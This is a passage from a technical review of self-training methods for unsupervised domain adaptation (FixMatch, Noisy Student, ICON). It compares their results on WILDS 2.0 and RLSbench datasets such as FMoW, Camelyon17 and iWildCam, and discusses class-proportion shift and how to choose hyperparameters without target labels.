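FixMatch did worse than ERM on both FMoW and Camelyon17. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that relabelling in every batch, which Noisy Student avoids, may hurt generalisation. But in their own check on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target, FixMatch raised average accuracy by 14 points and Noisy Student by only 4.

A larger re-test also complicates the explanation. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) trained more than 30,000 models on 560 pairs of source and target data, made from 14 datasets by varying how common each class was in the target. The table compares the two studies. The RLSbench figures are averages over several targets, including some from the same years or hospitals as the source data, so comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

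| Study and dataset | Score | ERM | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS 2.0, FMoW | Worst region | 34.8% | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| RLSbench, FMoW | Average | 69.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| WILDS 2.0, Camelyon17 | Average | 82.0% | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| RLSbench, Camelyon17 | Average | 77.0% | 86.3% | 79.3% |
| WILDS 2.0's check, DomainNet | Average | 35.9% | 50.2% | 39.7% |

The studies disagree less about FMoW than they seem to. FixMatch made little difference to average accuracy there, lowering it by 0.6 points in RLSbench and raising it by 0.3 in Garg and colleagues' experiments with random starting weights. Its large gains came on other datasets. Noisy Student did not raise average accuracy on FMoW in RLSbench either, so its gain in the worst region may depend on the setup or may not show up in the average.

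Low starting accuracy alone cannot explain the loss, because ERM was about equally accurate on DomainNet's sketches and in FMoW's worst region. The distortions are a more likely explanation. Reducing the number of colours in a photograph or exaggerating its contrast can make it look more like a drawing, so a correct label can spread from photographs to sketches, but no comparable distortion makes a school in the Americas look like one in Africa. This is an inference from the theory of label spreading, and neither study tested it. Tuning may also have contributed, because the DomainNet check used labelled sketches to choose the settings, whereas the FMoW runs had no labels from the test years.

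On Camelyon17 the result did reverse, possibly because of the mix of classes. Half the labelled patches in WILDS 2.0 contain tumour tissue, in both the training and test sets, but the researchers expect only about 5% of the unlabelled patches to contain it. A model that keeps relabelling such a pool can drift towards predicting "normal", which lowers accuracy on a test set that is half tumour. In RLSbench, the unlabelled data and the test data for each target have the same class proportions. Noisy Student used the same skewed pool in WILDS 2.0 and still improved, perhaps because its fixed labels gave this drift less chance to build up.

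Garg, Erickson and colleagues found that a change in class proportions is a common cause of failure. When the change was severe, every popular adaptation method they tested on images fell below ERM, except Noisy Student. They propose two corrections:

1. During training, draw the unlabelled examples so that every pseudo-label is equally common.
2. After training, estimate how common each class is in the target data and adjust the predicted probabilities to match.

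The corrections often added 2 to 10 points under large changes, but they did not help everywhere. On FMoW, balancing the pseudo-labels lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 68.4% to 64.9%. On CivilComments, Pseudo-Label raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%, while ERM with only the second correction reached 89.1%. The corrections, like per-class thresholds, cannot balance the groups within a class. The study reports no accuracy for the identity groups.

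### Unlabelled data from other domains

The unlabelled iWildCam images came from 3,215 cameras that supplied no labelled training images or test images. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the difference between cameras may explain why no method improved on ERM, since FixMatch was designed for labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution. But training on these images with their true labels raised the score by almost 12 points, so they contained a lot of information useful for the test cameras.

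Part of the problem may be that about 13% of the unlabelled images (108,452) show species absent from the labelled training and test sets, so none of the available labels was correct for them. The researchers left these images out of the run with true labels but included them in the self-training runs. Because this version of Noisy Student had no confidence filter, it labelled every one of them as some other species. Xie and colleagues had filtered their unlabelled images for this reason.

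Unlabelled data from the target domain does not guarantee a gain either. The PovertyMap runs used images from the test countries and still did worse than ERM.

### Choosing settings without target labels

The learning rate, confidence threshold and stopping time all affect the result, but a practitioner adapting a model to a new hospital or year has no labels from that setting to choose them with. Researchers have handled this in three ways, which give different impressions of how well the same method works.

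The most generous way to tune a method is on labelled target data, though anyone who has those labels could also train on them. Tuning this way is common in domain adaptation research, and Sagawa and colleagues did it in their DomainNet check to match earlier work, noting that it overestimates performance.

Their main experiments used labelled data from a third distribution instead. This does not leak information about the test distribution, but it still requires labelled data from another shifted domain, such as a fourth hospital. Validating with a group measure, such as worst-group accuracy, also requires group labels.

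Using only held-out source data, Garg, Erickson and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for ERM, applied it to every method, and stopped training when source accuracy peaked. When they chose the stopping point by target accuracy instead, results improved by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. The improvement on images grew as the class proportions shifted further.

The WILDS 2.0 results show that source accuracy can be a misleading way to choose between methods. On Camelyon17, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both reached 91.3% at the training hospitals, slightly above ERM's 90.6%, but at the new hospital they were 14 and 11 points below ERM, respectively.

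Knowing when to stop self-training can be just as hard. *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023) tracked FixMatch on VisDA's shift from renderings to photographs. Accuracy on the photographs rose at first but soon began to fall, and the training loss, which had already levelled off, didn't reveal the decline. The classifier increasingly disagreed with the natural clusters in the photographs on pairs of images that those clusters grouped correctly. This suggests that continued self-training made it rely more on features specific to the renderings.

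### A later method that uses clusters

*Make the U in UDA Matter* proposes a method, ICON, to counter this. ICON groups the target images into as many clusters as there are classes, without using source labels. It then trains a classifier to group source images by label and target images by cluster, with a further penalty that discourages fitting one domain at the expense of the other. If a spurious feature separates the classes in the source data but does not separate the clusters in the target data, the classifier has to rely on other features.

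| Dataset | ERM | Best self-training or self-supervised result in WILDS 2.0 | ICON | ERM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 34.8% | 37.8% | 39.9% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Amazon | 54.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 | not run |

On FMoW, ICON used Noisy Student as its self-training component and recovered about 21% of the gain from true labels, up from 13%. ICON's 2.2-point gain over ERM on CivilComments is promising, but ERM's results there had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On Amazon, ICON beat ERM by half a point, which is less than the effect of a single review on the accuracy of the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

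The clusters are useful only if they follow the classes. If photographs of birds were clustered by water and land backgrounds instead, the same training would teach the classifier to use the background. On FMoW, the researchers processed the features beforehand to make the clusters follow the classes more closely. They tested each component's effect only on average accuracy for Office-Home and VisDA, so we can't tell which component helped FMoW's worst region.

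ICON improved little, if at all, on PovertyMap. The paper reports a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.48 for ERM, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 0.49 for ERM with image distortions and 0.50 without them. The researchers switched off self-training for PovertyMap and three other datasets because it did not work well there. They suggest that ICON struggled on PovertyMap because no pre-trained encoder was available for these satellite images, and because wealth is continuous and has no natural number of clusters.
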